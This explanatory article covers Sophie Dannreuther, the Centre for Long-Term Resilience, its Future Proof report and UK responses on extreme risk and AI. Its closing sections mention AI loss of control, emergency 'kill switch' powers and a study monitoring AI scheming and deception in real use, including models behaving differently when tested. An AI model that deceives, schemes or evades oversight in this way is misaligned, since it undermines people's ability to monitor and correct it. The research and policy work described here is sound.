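# Sophie Dannreuther and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience on extreme risk policy

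## Who is Sophie Dannreuther, and how does the Centre for Long-Term Resilience try to influence government?

Sophie Dannreuther is a former British civil servant who co-founded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that advises the UK government on global disasters. She is best known for *Future Proof*, a June 2021 report whose lead authors were the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, her co-founder Angus Mercer and Dannreuther. The report set out what the government should do over the next twelve months about engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence and its own handling of risk. It came out more than a year before ChatGPT, when CLTR had not yet hired anyone.

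Ord and colleagues use "extreme risk" broadly to mean a high-impact threat with global reach. The term covers both global catastrophic risks and existential risks. Global catastrophic risks could cause very large loss of life or value across the world, and many researchers set the threshold at the death of a tenth of the human population. Existential risks could cause human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Because humanity can't recover from an existential catastrophe, there are no past cases from which to estimate how often one happens. In *The Precipice*, Ord roughly estimates the chance of one over the next hundred years at one in six. Spread evenly, that is about one in 550 each year, which a minister who serves for two years can easily ignore, and about 14% over an eighty-year life.

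The Centre for Long-Term Resilience counts Covid-19 as an extreme risk event on its *About* page, though the pandemic killed far less than a tenth of humanity. This loose usage helps in politics because everyone remembers Covid, but it also means that better preparation for another Covid can pass for preparation against something much worse.

The UK government assesses the main dangers to the country in the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). It publishes an unclassified version, the National Risk Register (NRR), which it updated in January 2025, according to its progress report on the Covid-19 Inquiry. Ord and colleagues thought the UK was fairly good at identifying risks by international standards, but found that neither document captured extreme risks well.

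### Career

Dannreuther worked in seven government departments before CLTR. The profile *Sophie Dannreuther*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge University research group she was affiliated with, lists her most recent government posts as strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government departments, and policy and partnerships officer at the Department for International Development. Mercer came from the same department. A lawyer by training, he had been its head of external affairs and a speechwriter in the Secretary of State's office, and before that a senior manager at a public affairs consultancy, according to CSER's profile *Angus Mercer*. Both founders knew how departments make decisions and how to put a case to them, though neither was a specialist in pandemics or AI.

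While still in government, Dannreuther co-founded the High Impact Policy Engine (HIPE), a grassroots group that used data and evidence to help civil servants get the most out of their careers. HIPE has since become Impactful Government Careers. The EA Forum entry *Impactful Government Careers* describes workshops, events, research and one-to-one coaching for officials who want to do the most good they can. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where effort and money do the most good. HIPE took much the same approach to careers in Whitehall.

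CLTR was originally called Alpenglow, and its legal entity is still Alpenglow Group Limited. The company dates from 11 November 2019, and Companies House's *ALPENGLOW GROUP LIMITED* page shows Mercer as a director from that day. It then appointed as directors Jade Leung and Cassidy Nelson, who both later contributed to *Future Proof*. Dannreuther joined the board after them, on 18 December 2020. CLTR and CSER both call her a founder, and she may have worked for the company before joining its board.

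According to CSER, she was in charge of the centre's relations with academics, and she also led its work on how institutions make decisions and how best to explain extreme risks. By about May 2024, CLTR's *Our Team* page gave her title as "Founder, Director & Head of External Affairs" and listed her on the board. The last dated record, from company filings, is Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited* listing, which shows that on 31 December 2024 she stopped being a director and a "person with significant control", the legal term for someone with a decisive say over a company. She may have continued other work for CLTR, but profiles that call her its director are out of date.

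### Statements in her own name

Very little of CLTR's published work carries Dannreuther's name, and she wrote even less of it alone. The fullest piece is *Extreme risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, an essay she and Ord signed in mid-2021. They ask for "an insurance policy for the most extreme risks we face" and welcome a speech that week in which the minister Penny Mordaunt spoke of making the UK the most resilient nation on earth. Because the next pandemic could well be man-made, they want the government to ensure that all synthesised DNA is screened for dangerous pathogens and to regulate the machines that make it. They also want extreme risks to be at the centre of the planned National Resilience Strategy and built into the coming AI strategy and biosecurity review. Finally, they propose that Britain lead an international network of experts who would compare approaches to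 risk assessment and examine why some countries were readier for Covid-19 than others.

The essay's opening paragraphs follow the executive summary of *Future Proof* almost word for word, which makes it hard to distinguish an individual voice. A paper with the same title as the essay, by Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer, takes the international idea further, proposing annual meetings of chief risk officers and a possible route to a treaty. Dannreuther did not co-write that paper.

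Her only notable solo statement is polite praise for CLTR's first two employees, who were hired in late 2021 or early 2022. In the centre's announcement, she commended their "values, expertise and commitment to building great teams". Her views on most specific questions of AI or biosecurity policy are therefore unrecorded. What she co-signed in 2021 is fair evidence of what she supported then. Later papers by CLTR's specialists are evidence of the organisation's position, and attributing them to her would be a guess.

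### How the centre works

The founders of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) thought that urgent political business keeps distracting policymakers from long-term problems. Academics who study those problems seldom write in a form officials can use. The centre tries to help with both problems, and it describes this service as giving government "extra hands".

The Centre's work starts with turning research into short, priced proposals. *Future Proof* condenses contributions from researchers at Oxford and Cambridge into a table of 19 recommended actions under four headings: biosecurity, AI, risk management and research funding. Each heading is coloured by how much attention government had already given it, from green (extensive) through amber to red (almost none). Climate change and nuclear security are not main subjects because policymakers already gave them more attention. Ten of the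 actions are priced, at a total of about £53 million a year plus a one-off prize of £3 million. Nearly two thirds of the annual sum, £35 million, would provide free computing power for AI safety research and other socially useful projects. Setting up a dedicated red team to challenge government plans and find their weaknesses, and making such exercises normal practice, would cost £800,000 a year.

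The authors compare those figures with the cost of Covid-19, which was over £300 billion in 2020 alone. The comparison is an effective way to get a Treasury official's attention, but it is incomplete as economics because it gives the size of a loss without showing how much any particular measure would reduce the chance of it.

Timing matters nearly as much as content. In 2021 the government was preparing a Comprehensive Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets, and had promised a national resilience strategy, an AI strategy and a biosecurity review. Officials drafting such documents need material, and they can put a costed proposal into a budget bid with little further work. Ord and colleagues therefore proposed actions for the next twelve months and named the reviews they wanted to influence. Allies helped publicise the work. On launch day Haydn Belfield of CSER and Tildy Stokes,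 a consultant to CLTR who had co-founded the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, argued for the research proposals in *Boosting R&D spending on extreme risks will make Britain safer*.

*Future Proof* opens with seven endorsements. Five are from British politicians: the Conservatives Baroness Neville-Jones and Sir Oliver Letwin, Labour's Lord Browne and Lord Harris, and the Liberal Democrat MP Wera Hobhouse. The other two are from the astronomer Lord Rees and Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programs. Several are aimed at a particular reader in government. Neville-Jones, who sat on Parliament's joint committee on national security, called the cost of many of the changes "a rounding error in any Spending Review". Browne had been Defence Secretary. Support from all three parties makes a proposal harder for a minister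 to dismiss as one party's project and gives it some chance of surviving a change of government.

The seven people who praised the report are less independent of its authors than they first appear. Rees co-founded CSER, and Browne was a visiting researcher there. Mercer and Dannreuther were both CSER affiliates, and other CSER staff worked on the report. The praise shows that senior people were willing to endorse the report publicly, but it is weaker evidence that outsiders had examined the proposals and found them sound.

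After publishing a report, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience does most of its work in meetings and by commenting on drafts. The report's summary ends with an offer to introduce officials to the experts or run a policy workshop. Between March and May 2024, for example, staff completed a brief on risk governance at AI companies for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on its draft assessments of chronic risks, according to the Centre's *Our Work* page. They also gave evidence to committees in both Houses of Parliament and briefed Labour representatives on how a government might organise its risk management, shortly before the general election that brought Labour to power.

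CLTR also helps to place experts inside government, according to the EA Forum's entry on the centre. These experts are more involved than they would be if they only gave briefings, since they are present when colleagues draft the policy. Their work belongs to the department, which makes the centre's contribution harder to trace.

### Staff and money

The centre planned to grow from its two founders to six people by the summer of 2022. Its team page from 2024 lists eleven, and Endole reports fifteen employees for the financial year ending in November 2024, up from eight a year earlier. Cash in the bank rose by £1.08 million that year to £3.84 million. Several of the new people had already worked on *Future Proof*. Jess Whittlestone became head of AI policy, Cassidy Nelson became head of biosecurity policy, and Piers Millett joined the board in November 2024.

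Early money came largely from donors concerned with humanity's long-term survival. According to the EA Forum, CLTR had received over $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, and $100,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruist projects. The same entry lists over £1 million from a private foundation with broader interests, including grants that benefit poorer countries. In October 2024, the centre announced in *New grant announcement and match fund now live* that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with close ties to effective altruism, would give it £4 million over three years. Open Philanthropy states on its grant page that it will also match other donations pound for pound, up to a further £3 million. If CLTR raised enough to claim the full match, Open Philanthropy would supply £7 million of a £10 million total.

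### Effective altruism and independence

One objection to such dependence is that it gives a few wealthy donors, who share one view of which dangers matter most, an influence over public policy that voters never gave them. CLTR's staffing and priorities lend this objection some support. Its first operations manager, Gabriella Overödder, had run Effective Altruism Sweden, and she later became chief of staff and a director. The centre's focus on AI and biosecurity matches two of Open Philanthropy's priorities. A department short of staff may accept free expertise without asking who chose the subject, and people worried about other problems may have no experts to offer.

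The Centre for Long-Term Resilience says it is independent and non-partisan. It says it draws on "some of the ideas" of effective altruism, chiefly the preference for problems that are important, neglected and tractable, as well as on private-sector risk management, civil service reform and concern for the victims of disasters. The timing and terms of its funding are better evidence of independence than its own assurance. Ord and colleagues chose AI and biosecurity in 2021, three years before Open Philanthropy's grant, so the grant cannot explain the choice. The grant is also for general support rather than for a particular paper. Neither fact rules out donor influence, however, because donors can shape an agenda simply by funding organisations that already agree with them.

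A related worry concerns officials themselves. The forum essay *Ideological tensions between effective altruism and the UK* argues that British civil servants can have an immense impact, but that the principles of the civil service and effective altruism clash seriously. Civil servants carry out the priorities of the government of the day, while an effective altruist arrives with a ranking of problems already worked out. A network like HIPE can help officials find useful work within the government's priorities, but encouraging them to pursue their own would be much harder to justify.

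### Testing for influence

How much this matters depends on whether CLTR changes policy. We can judge that for each measure by checking whether the government adopted it, whether CLTR advised on it beforehand, and whether there is evidence that the government adopted it because of that advice.

The Cabinet Office's work on chronic, or slow-moving, risks shows why CLTR's influence is usually hard to trace. CLTR commented on six draft assessments in the spring of 2024, and the UK Government published a Chronic Risks Analysis in July 2025. Without both the drafts and CLTR's comments, outsiders cannot tell whether the advice changed the text.

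Other people were also pressing the same points. A House of Lords committee took evidence on national risk planning during the pandemic, and the list of witnesses in its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, runs to about twelve pages. Any reform that followed could have had many sources, and praise from allies does not show which of them mattered. CSER (2021) reported that *Future Proof* had gone down well "at the highest levels", but CSER's own staff had helped to write it. Founders Pledge has recommended CLTR to donors, but that too is more a judgement of promise than a record of decisions changed. Better evidence would be an official's account of why a department acted, or distinctive wording that passed from a CLTR paper into a government document.

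## What did the Future Proof report argue, and has the UK changed how it manages extreme risks?

In *Future Proof*, Ord and colleagues argue that the worst dangers to humanity came from nature until the atomic bomb was built in 1945. Since then humanity has been able to destroy itself, and new technology keeps adding to the danger. The report calls the present level of extreme risk "unsustainably high". Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in six per century. If it stayed at that level, humanity would have only about a 16% chance of avoiding one for the next thousand years.

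Covid-19 explains the timing of Future Proof, which compares the public mood of 2021 to immunity after an infection. People wanted protection from the next disaster, but the paper expected that feeling to fade. It argued that the government had to put lasting safeguards in place before then, and that these had to cover more than another natural pandemic. The Integrated Review, the government's security and foreign policy plan of March 2021, had just promised a national resilience strategy that would include unlikely but catastrophic threats. Ord and his colleagues offered details for that strategy and described the result as an insurance policy.

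Specialists contributed to each chapter alongside the three lead authors. Sam Hilton, a research affiliate at CSER, contributed to the risk management chapter. Cassidy Nelson, Gregory Lewis and Piers Millett of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked on biosecurity, and Haydn Belfield of CSER worked on research funding. Future Proof's full author list also includes Jess Whittlestone, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, who specialise in AI. As a lead author, Dannreuther endorsed the whole programme, but Hilton, who had already co-written a paper on risk management, probably contributed more to that part of it.

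### Does the insurance pay for itself?

The priced proposals would cost £53.4 million a year, and Covid-19 cost roughly £300 billion in 2020. The programme would therefore break even if it lowered the yearly chance of another such loss by about 0.018 percentage points, or 1 in 5,600.

That is a low bar. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic from an unknown pathogen at between 5% and 25% over five years, or at least 1% a year. If such a pandemic cost what Covid-19 cost in 2020, the programme would have to remove less than a fiftieth of the risk to clear it.

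The £300 billion is a rough figure, based on the rise in the forecast government deficit for 2020/21 from £55 billion before the pandemic to £394 billion in November 2020. It understates the loss because it excludes the deaths and any losses in later years. The total cost given for the proposals is also too low, because it excludes those that were not priced, including extra research on AI safety and biosecurity.

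A more serious gap is that the report doesn't estimate how much each measure would reduce the risk. Free computing power for researchers, the largest item, might do little to stop a pandemic. The main risk management reforms cost £8.3 million a year and would break even if they lowered the yearly chance of disaster by about 1 in 36,000, a change too small to detect. The same arithmetic would justify almost any cheap measure, including a useless one, so the case for each proposal depends on having a good reason to expect it to work.

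### Faults in the risk assessment

Ord and colleagues found faults in the government's risk assessment, the NSRA. They found that it tended to leave out future risks and improbable ones, which excludes most extreme risks. They also thought its central idea, the "reasonable worst-case scenario", lacked a clear definition and could confuse decision-makers. They wanted the NSRA to examine how well existing defences would hold up, since two equally likely disasters call for different treatment if the country is ready for only one.

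Before Covid-19, for example, the NRR estimated that an emerging infectious disease other than influenza could cause up to 100 deaths. The Lords committee on risk planning traced this figure to the September 2017 edition. Officials had ranked pandemics among the gravest security risks for a decade, but they had planned for influenza. According to Ord and colleagues, the low estimate for other diseases led to plans that focused too heavily on flu, and the influenza strategy had no plan for a lockdown.

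### Three lines of defence

Better assessment achieves little if nobody has to act on it. The report's main remedy is a model from industry called the three lines of defence, in which one group manages a risk, a second oversees it and an independent third audits both. In government it would work as follows:

- **Departments** would manage extreme risks day to day through Risk Ownership Units of two to six civil servants. The authors' first estimate was that eight new units would be enough. One in the business department, for example, might prepare the electricity grid for solar storms and cyberattacks.
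- **An Office of Risk Management** under a Chief Risk Officer would oversee the departments. It would assign each risk to a minister, check the minister's plans and regularly assess where the country was vulnerable.
- **A National Extreme Risks Institute** would audit the whole system and answer to Parliament. Its staff would have security clearance, and ideally it would have an endowment to protect it from spending cuts.

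For a new pathogen, for instance, the health department would write the plan. The Chief Risk Officer would ask whether the plan covered a virus that spreads differently from flu, and if it didn't, the institute would report that publicly.

Such a structure could become another silo, cut off from the people who make policy. Ord and colleagues acknowledge this danger but reply that the main problem is a lack of accountability, more than poor coordination. Ministers always have something more urgent to do, so preparation slips when no single person is responsible for risk. An oversight committee would bring the three bodies together. Ord and colleagues also describe a lighter option in which the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, does the auditing, though it would lack the institute's expertise.

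*Future Proof* explains well why governments neglect rare disasters, but it is less convincing on whether so much new machinery would end that neglect. It cites standard practice in industry and an independent institute that assesses risks in Switzerland, but no government that had tried the full model.

### Red teams and the discount rate

Hilton's chapter also proposes a permanent red team of experienced people with security clearance. They would run exercises on events such as a major cyberattack, the release of a virus or a long loss of internet access, and senior officials would have to take responsibility for the lessons. Ord and colleagues warn that a red team may discover weaknesses that are dangerous to publish, and that a team that doesn't understand the institution it is testing can create a false sense of security.

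A more technical proposal concerns the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to judging whether a policy is worth its cost. The Treasury discounts future costs and benefits by 3.5% a year, so a disaster that would cost £1 billion in thirty years' time counts as about £356 million today. A £450 million measure that was certain to prevent it would fail the test. At 2%, the same disaster counts as about £552 million and the measure passes.

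Ord and colleagues ask the Treasury to lower the discount rate, though they don't name a new figure. They also want the rate to fall faster over long periods and "pure time preference", the part that values a benefit less simply because it comes later, to be set at zero. Discounting also usually assumes that people in the future will be richer, so an extra pound will matter less to them. Ord and colleagues point out that the formula fails for a disaster big enough to shrink the economy. But a lower rate would help railways and flood defences as much as pandemic planning, so it would do little to give extreme risks higher priority.

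### Why there is still no Chief Risk Officer

The proposal for a Chief Risk Officer soon gained other supporters. In December 2021 the Lords committee told Parliament that the risk system was deficient and biased against unlikely but severe risks. It recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, outside the departments and led by a Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would both set standards and audit them, whereas *Future Proof* had given those jobs to separate organisations.

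Two committee members, Lord Rees and Lord Browne, had endorsed *Future Proof*, and Cassidy Nelson gave evidence to the committee. These connections may have helped advance the idea. But the Lords had set up the committee in October 2020, before *Future Proof* came out, and the committee heard 85 witnesses.

Ministers neither accepted nor rejected the proposal. In the UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022), they agreed with the principle of stronger accountability and promised to consider a Chief Risk Officer after a review of crisis capabilities and the Covid-19 Inquiry. Until then, they would work through existing structures, including a new head of the risk management profession. They warned that a new post might unintentionally weaken the accountability of the people most responsible for managing each risk.

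This worry is reasonable, because a health minister who knows that someone else answers for pandemic planning may pay less attention to it. *Future Proof* tries to prevent this by keeping ministers accountable for their own risks. But it also makes the Chief Risk Officer the "single point of accountability" for risk across government, so ministers and the officer could blame each other after a failure.

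The UK Government published the promised strategy, called the Resilience Framework, on 19 December 2022. It described a new Resilience Directorate, which the government had created to prevent and reduce risks as well as deal with their consequences. A separate COBR Unit, named after the government's emergency committee, would handle crises. Together they replaced the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which had planned for emergencies.

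Two days later, in CLTR's *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework*, Ginns and Dannreuther (2022) welcomed the framework as a first step. They judged that the government had more to do to achieve the "fundamental step change" it should be aiming for, and asked Britain to press for an international forum on extreme risks.

Her co-author, James Ginns, led CLTR's work on risk management and had been Chief Risk Officer of the airline Cathay Pacific (*CLTR appoints James Ginns as Head of Risk Management Policy*). In March 2023 he told Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that the framework lacked a Chief Risk Officer and the three lines of defence, and that without them the government would not have clear accountability or avoid silos (*UK Resilience*, 2023). But he welcomed the separation of long-term planning from crisis response, because urgent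 work had previously crowded out the long term. Lord Harris, another witness who had endorsed *Future Proof*, worried that the two teams would not learn from each other.

CLTR continued to press for reform in its spring 2024 briefing for Labour, which recommended a model built around the three lines. In July that year the Covid-19 Inquiry's first report recommended an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness and the regular use of red teams. It also called for the Cabinet Office to lead on emergencies that affect the whole country, a change covered in the UK Government's *Module 1 Implementation Update*.

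The Labour government published its Resilience Action Plan in July 2025. The minister Pat McFadden called resilience "a measure of insurance" when he presented the plan to the Commons (Hansard, 2025). Ord and colleagues had used the same comparison, but it is a common one, so he may not have taken it from them. The government also merged the Resilience Directorate and the COBR Unit that year. The merger may answer Lord Harris's concern, but it undoes the separation that Ginns had valued.

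A year later, when the UK Government (2026) reported on the plan's implementation, it still assigned each risk to a lead department. It argued that this makes accountability clear and leaves the work to those with the most relevant expertise and contacts. Five "Chief Resilience Officers" are now in post or being recruited, but they work for local emergency partnerships and have no authority over Whitehall departments. The government has in effect refused to appoint a national Chief Risk Officer, for much the same reason ministers gave when they postponed the decision in 2022.

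The UK has gone further in opening its plans to outside challenge. The Cabinet Office tested a system of independent panels in December 2025 and has committed to using them to examine its plans for the most serious national emergencies. The panels would do some of the work that *Future Proof* intended for an institute answering to Parliament, but the Cabinet Office convenes them itself.

The government also set up its first dedicated red team for the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, an internal check on whether the country could cope with its planning scenarios. The team examined all 23 response capabilities. The red team is the closest match to anything in Hilton's chapter, but it came five years after the chapter and after the Inquiry had made a similar recommendation. Neither the 2022 response nor the 2026 implementation report contains a commitment on the discount rate.

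### Who extended the risk assessment to five years?

The NSRA used to cover a two-year period. In its March 2022 response, the UK Government agreed to assess some risks over periods of up to five years. The public evidence suggests that other people were mainly responsible for this change, though CLTR's supporters could reasonably want to count it as a success for CLTR.

*Future Proof* criticised the assessment for neglecting future risks. The Lords committee, not *Future Proof*, proposed a five-year horizon, with an additional 15-year assessment for chronic, unlikely and especially serious risks. *Future Proof* also mentions an outside review of the method, which the government had commissioned and which was already under way. The Royal Academy of Engineering describes this review in its *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*. A University of Sheffield engineer led the Academy's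 work, and the university's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* connects it with the register that followed.

The government's 2022 response credits the Academy and the Lords committee and doesn't name CLTR. Several hundred people contributed to the review, including academics and parliamentarians, so the centre may have had some part in the change, but nothing published shows that its part was decisive. Ginns wanted the change to go much further, and told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that the NSRA should cover at least the next 15 years.

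The reform makes a large exception for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyberattacks. They keep the two-year horizon because officials think estimates of these risks become too uncertain after that. The exception presumably also covers the deliberate release of an engineered pathogen, one of the main concerns in *Future Proof*.

### The register in 2026

Other changes to the NSRA have been slow or have differed from what Future Proof proposed. Ministers agreed in 2022 to use several scenarios for a risk where a single one would mislead, but in 2026 the UK Government was still reviewing how to do this, with changes due from 2027. The review also covers vulnerability, but mainly that of the people an emergency would hit hardest. Ord and colleagues had meant weaknesses in the country's defences, which the National Capabilities Assessment comes closer to measuring.

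Officials now assess slow-moving dangers separately from sudden ones, in the Chronic Risks Analysis. A related study of trends to 2050 is paused before a new phase, according to the UK Government's *Resilience to long-term trends and transitions to 2050*.

The latest NRR came out on 14 July 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. It covers 95 risks, and its treatment of pandemics has changed greatly since the estimate of 100 deaths. Planners now assume that an unknown disease could make up to half the population ill, and give it the highest impact score.

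The method is still poorly suited to extreme risks. According to the UK Government's guide, a reasonable worst case excludes "highly unlikely extremes", which keeps planning proportionate but removes the events that most concerned Ord. The highest impact score is "catastrophic", which a major failure of the water supply already receives, so a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity could score no higher. The classified NSRA may go further, since the government withholds some sensitive risks from the public version.

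In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include loss of control over AI, in which systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. The July edition kept that classification. The government defines chronic risks as those that gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life, but a loss of control could also happen suddenly.

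## What did the centre ask for on AI, and what did the government do?

The AI chapter of *Future Proof* divides the dangers into misuse, accidents and structural risks. Misuse means using AI to cause harm, such as faking videos for political disruption. Accidents happen when a system behaves in unintended ways, like a self-driving car that misreads the road, and they become more serious as AI spreads into vehicles and energy systems. Structural risks build up slowly. Widespread AI could put many people out of work, entrench discrimination or concentrate power in a few companies and states. The chapter's contributors were Jess Whittlestone of CSER, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and Jade Leung, who worked at OpenAI and sat on CLTR's board.

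Loss of control, which later became central to CLTR's work on AI, fits this scheme poorly, because a system that works around its instructions is an accident only in the sense that nobody wanted it to happen. Ord and colleagues cover the subject separately, in a short warning that human-level AI would be an extreme risk if its aims did not match human values. They cite an unnamed survey of hundreds of scientists, whose median forecast for such AI was 2040. That forecast is now out of date. By late 2026, the best AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

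The costed proposals in the AI chapter total £2.3 million a year. Elsewhere, the report proposes £35 million for computing power and £5 million for a regulator of defence software. Together, these proposals make up about £42 million of the £53 million total, so a programme presented as a response to Covid-19 would have spent about four-fifths of its money on AI and computing.

### Experts and progress tracking

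Ord and colleagues feared that the UK would react to AI only after it had spread. They proposed spending £600,000 a year to measure progress in AI and its effects on society, either through a new body or by expanding work at the government's advisory Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. They wanted a further £1.5 million to bring technical specialists into government through a scheme modelled on TechCongress, an American fellowship that places technologists in Congress. Some would work in Parliament and others in departments such as the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence, where they would check AI systems used in policing, infrastructure and defence. Civil servants would also get funding to study AI, much as the Treasury already paid for officials to study economics.

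The government eventually did far more than this, in a different form. In November 2023, when it hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park, it launched the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute studies and tests the most advanced models. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), put its technical staff at over a hundred. The £1.5 million would have paid for fifteen people at £100,000 each. But the institute keeps its expertise in one place, while the 2021 plan would have spread it across the departments that buy and use AI.

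CLTR had asked for this kind of capacity more than two years earlier, so the institute passes the first two parts of the test of influence. It fails the third because there is a stronger explanation for what the government did. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by the following spring the heads of the leading AI companies were warning in public that their technology might cause human extinction, so ministers no longer needed a think tank to raise the subject. Leung, who was close to CLTR, later became the institute's chief technology officer, but that doesn't show that *Future Proof* led to the institute.

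### Computing power for research

The £35 million would have given researchers free or subsidised use of the specialised chips that train and run AI. Haydn Belfield argues in his chapter that recent breakthroughs had needed computing budgets that universities and charities could not afford, and that this had skewed research towards short-term aims. The fund would have supported AI safety research, medical and climate projects, independent audits of commercial and government systems, and open-source alternatives to commercial models.

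Britain now has a public AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and the Dawn supercomputer in Cambridge. In November 2023 the government put its investment at £300 million, more than the proposed fund would have provided in eight years. But the resource serves AI research in general, so its size is a poor measure of how much it does for safety.

The British scheme's name also suggests another origin, since it is almost the same as the American one. Ord and colleagues called their idea a "compute fund" and noted that the United States was already studying a National AI Research Resource. CLTR may have helped to make the idea familiar in Whitehall, but others were already discussing it.

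The plan to support open-source models through the 2021 fund has aged badly. Anyone can copy such a model and run it privately, so a government can't withdraw it in an emergency. CLTR has since asked for powers to restrict access to dangerous models, but those powers would not work on the most capable descendants of the models the fund was meant to support.

Belfield's chapter also asks for more money for AI safety research, without a figure. It names four subjects:

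- **Alignment** is the problem of getting a system to learn the goals its designers intend.
- **Robustness** means keeping it reliable in situations unlike its training, including deliberate attacks.
- **Interpretability** is the study of a system's inner workings, to see how it might fail.
- **Assurance** means obtaining strong evidence that a system is safe before using it where mistakes would be very costly.

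The AI Security Institute now funds outside research through its Challenge Fund, and one of the recipients is CLTR.

### Nuclear weapons

Ord and colleagues asked the Ministry of Defence for a credible promise to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which a state detects an attack and sends orders to its nuclear forces. Because of past nuclear near misses, they believed automation would make an accidental launch more likely without matching benefits. They also wanted Britain to seek an international agreement on keeping AI out of these systems, and to give up cyber operations, including intelligence gathering, against the nuclear command systems of countries that have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

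The government made a narrower promise in its Defence AI Strategy of June 2022, which commits Britain to keeping its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, however it uses AI in its strategic systems. Britain, France and the United States made a similar commitment at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference that summer.

Suppose an AI system sorts radar signals and reports an incoming attack, and a prime minister then orders a launch. Britain has kept its promise even if the warning was false, because a human made the decision. The 2021 proposal would have kept the AI out of the warning system. But under a complete ban, officials would have to decide which ordinary software counts as AI, and other countries could hardly check that Britain was complying.

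The British promise is closer to a recommendation from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which wanted the American government to affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. *Future Proof* cites that recommendation in support of its own, stricter one. The promise's wording is therefore little reason to credit CLTR with it.

### Autonomous weapons and defence software

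In 2021 the Ministry of Defence counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose a course of action without human oversight. Ord and colleagues objected that this was close to human-level intelligence and that no system then in development would qualify. Under this definition, Britain could have opposed lethal autonomous weapons while building weapons that many other countries would consider autonomous. They asked the ministry to adopt a definition closer to those used by other governments, which would also make UN arms-control talks easier.

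A House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems asked for a working definition in December 2023, and ministers declined to adopt one. Without a definition, it is hard to tell which weapons Britain's promises cover. Ministers still have some reason for caution, since a fixed definition can quickly become outdated and designers may build weapons that fall just outside it.

In his chapter on risk management, Sam Hilton proposes a Defence Software Safety Authority, which would cost £5 million a year. The armed forces already had safety regulators for several areas, including explosives, medical services and nuclear work. The new authority would regulate defence systems that use AI, and senior officials would be accountable for errors in buying them. The authority would set out its rules in a Joint Service Publication, the Ministry of Defence's usual format for instructions that apply across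 the forces.

The ministry issued a publication of that kind, on dependable AI, in November 2024, but it doesn't appear to have created the specialist regulator that was supposed to enforce the rules. The three lines of defence model is designed to prevent this arrangement, in which the people who manage a risk largely check themselves.

Stress-testing was the cheapest proposal, at £200,000 a year. Government computer and AI systems would face simulated attacks from development until just before retirement, and the armed forces would include such attacks in their exercises. The money would have paid for two or three specialists, enough to organise the testing but not to do much of it.

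The government has recently begun something similar with AI itself. Two pilots helped find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in its computer systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The fixes make government computers more secure, but they don't show whether the AI systems departments use are safe.

### Incident reporting and emergency powers

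CLTR's later AI policy came from Whittlestone's team. In 2024 the centre called for a system for reporting AI incidents, arguing that the government didn't know enough about what was already going wrong. The technology department had no up-to-date central record of failures in public service AI, misuse of AI systems, or harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, according to UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents*. Regulators would collect some reports, but each covers only its own sector, so they could miss new kinds of harm.

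In September 2025, nine months after Dannreuther left its board, CLTR turned to what ministers could do in a crisis. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* quotes its conclusion that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene". The existing safeguards depend heavily on voluntary commitments by AI companies. TIME reported that CLTR asked for powers to make the companies share information and to restrict public access to their models in an emergency, such as a terrorist attack or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

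The argument for such powers is that a government may act too late if it must first negotiate with a foreign company or pass a law. But cutting off a widely used model could disrupt hospitals and businesses, and ministers might use the power too readily. A workable law would need a high threshold for use, a time limit and some way to keep essential users connected.

Some MPs want the government to have a blunter power to shut down data centres if an AI system poses a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed this in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the security of essential services and their digital suppliers. He later told the Commons, in June 2026, that the UK could not "pull the plug" on a dangerous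 AI cyberattack, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026).

The idea later reached the House of Lords. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supported it in ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem*, but thought Britain also had to deal with its dependence on foreign technology. That dependence limits the amendment, because closing a British data centre would not stop a model running abroad. It would also shut down every other service in the building. CLTR's proposal is more precise because it targets access to a particular model. It would also give ministers information before they had to act.

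### Counting incidents on X

Until recently, most evidence that AI systems deceive people came from experiments. Critics doubted how much these showed, because some used artificial situations or prompted a model to play a villain, and because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. In *Scheming in the wild*, CLTR's Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases in ordinary use instead. The AI Security Institute paid for their prototype monitoring system, the Loss of Control Observatory.

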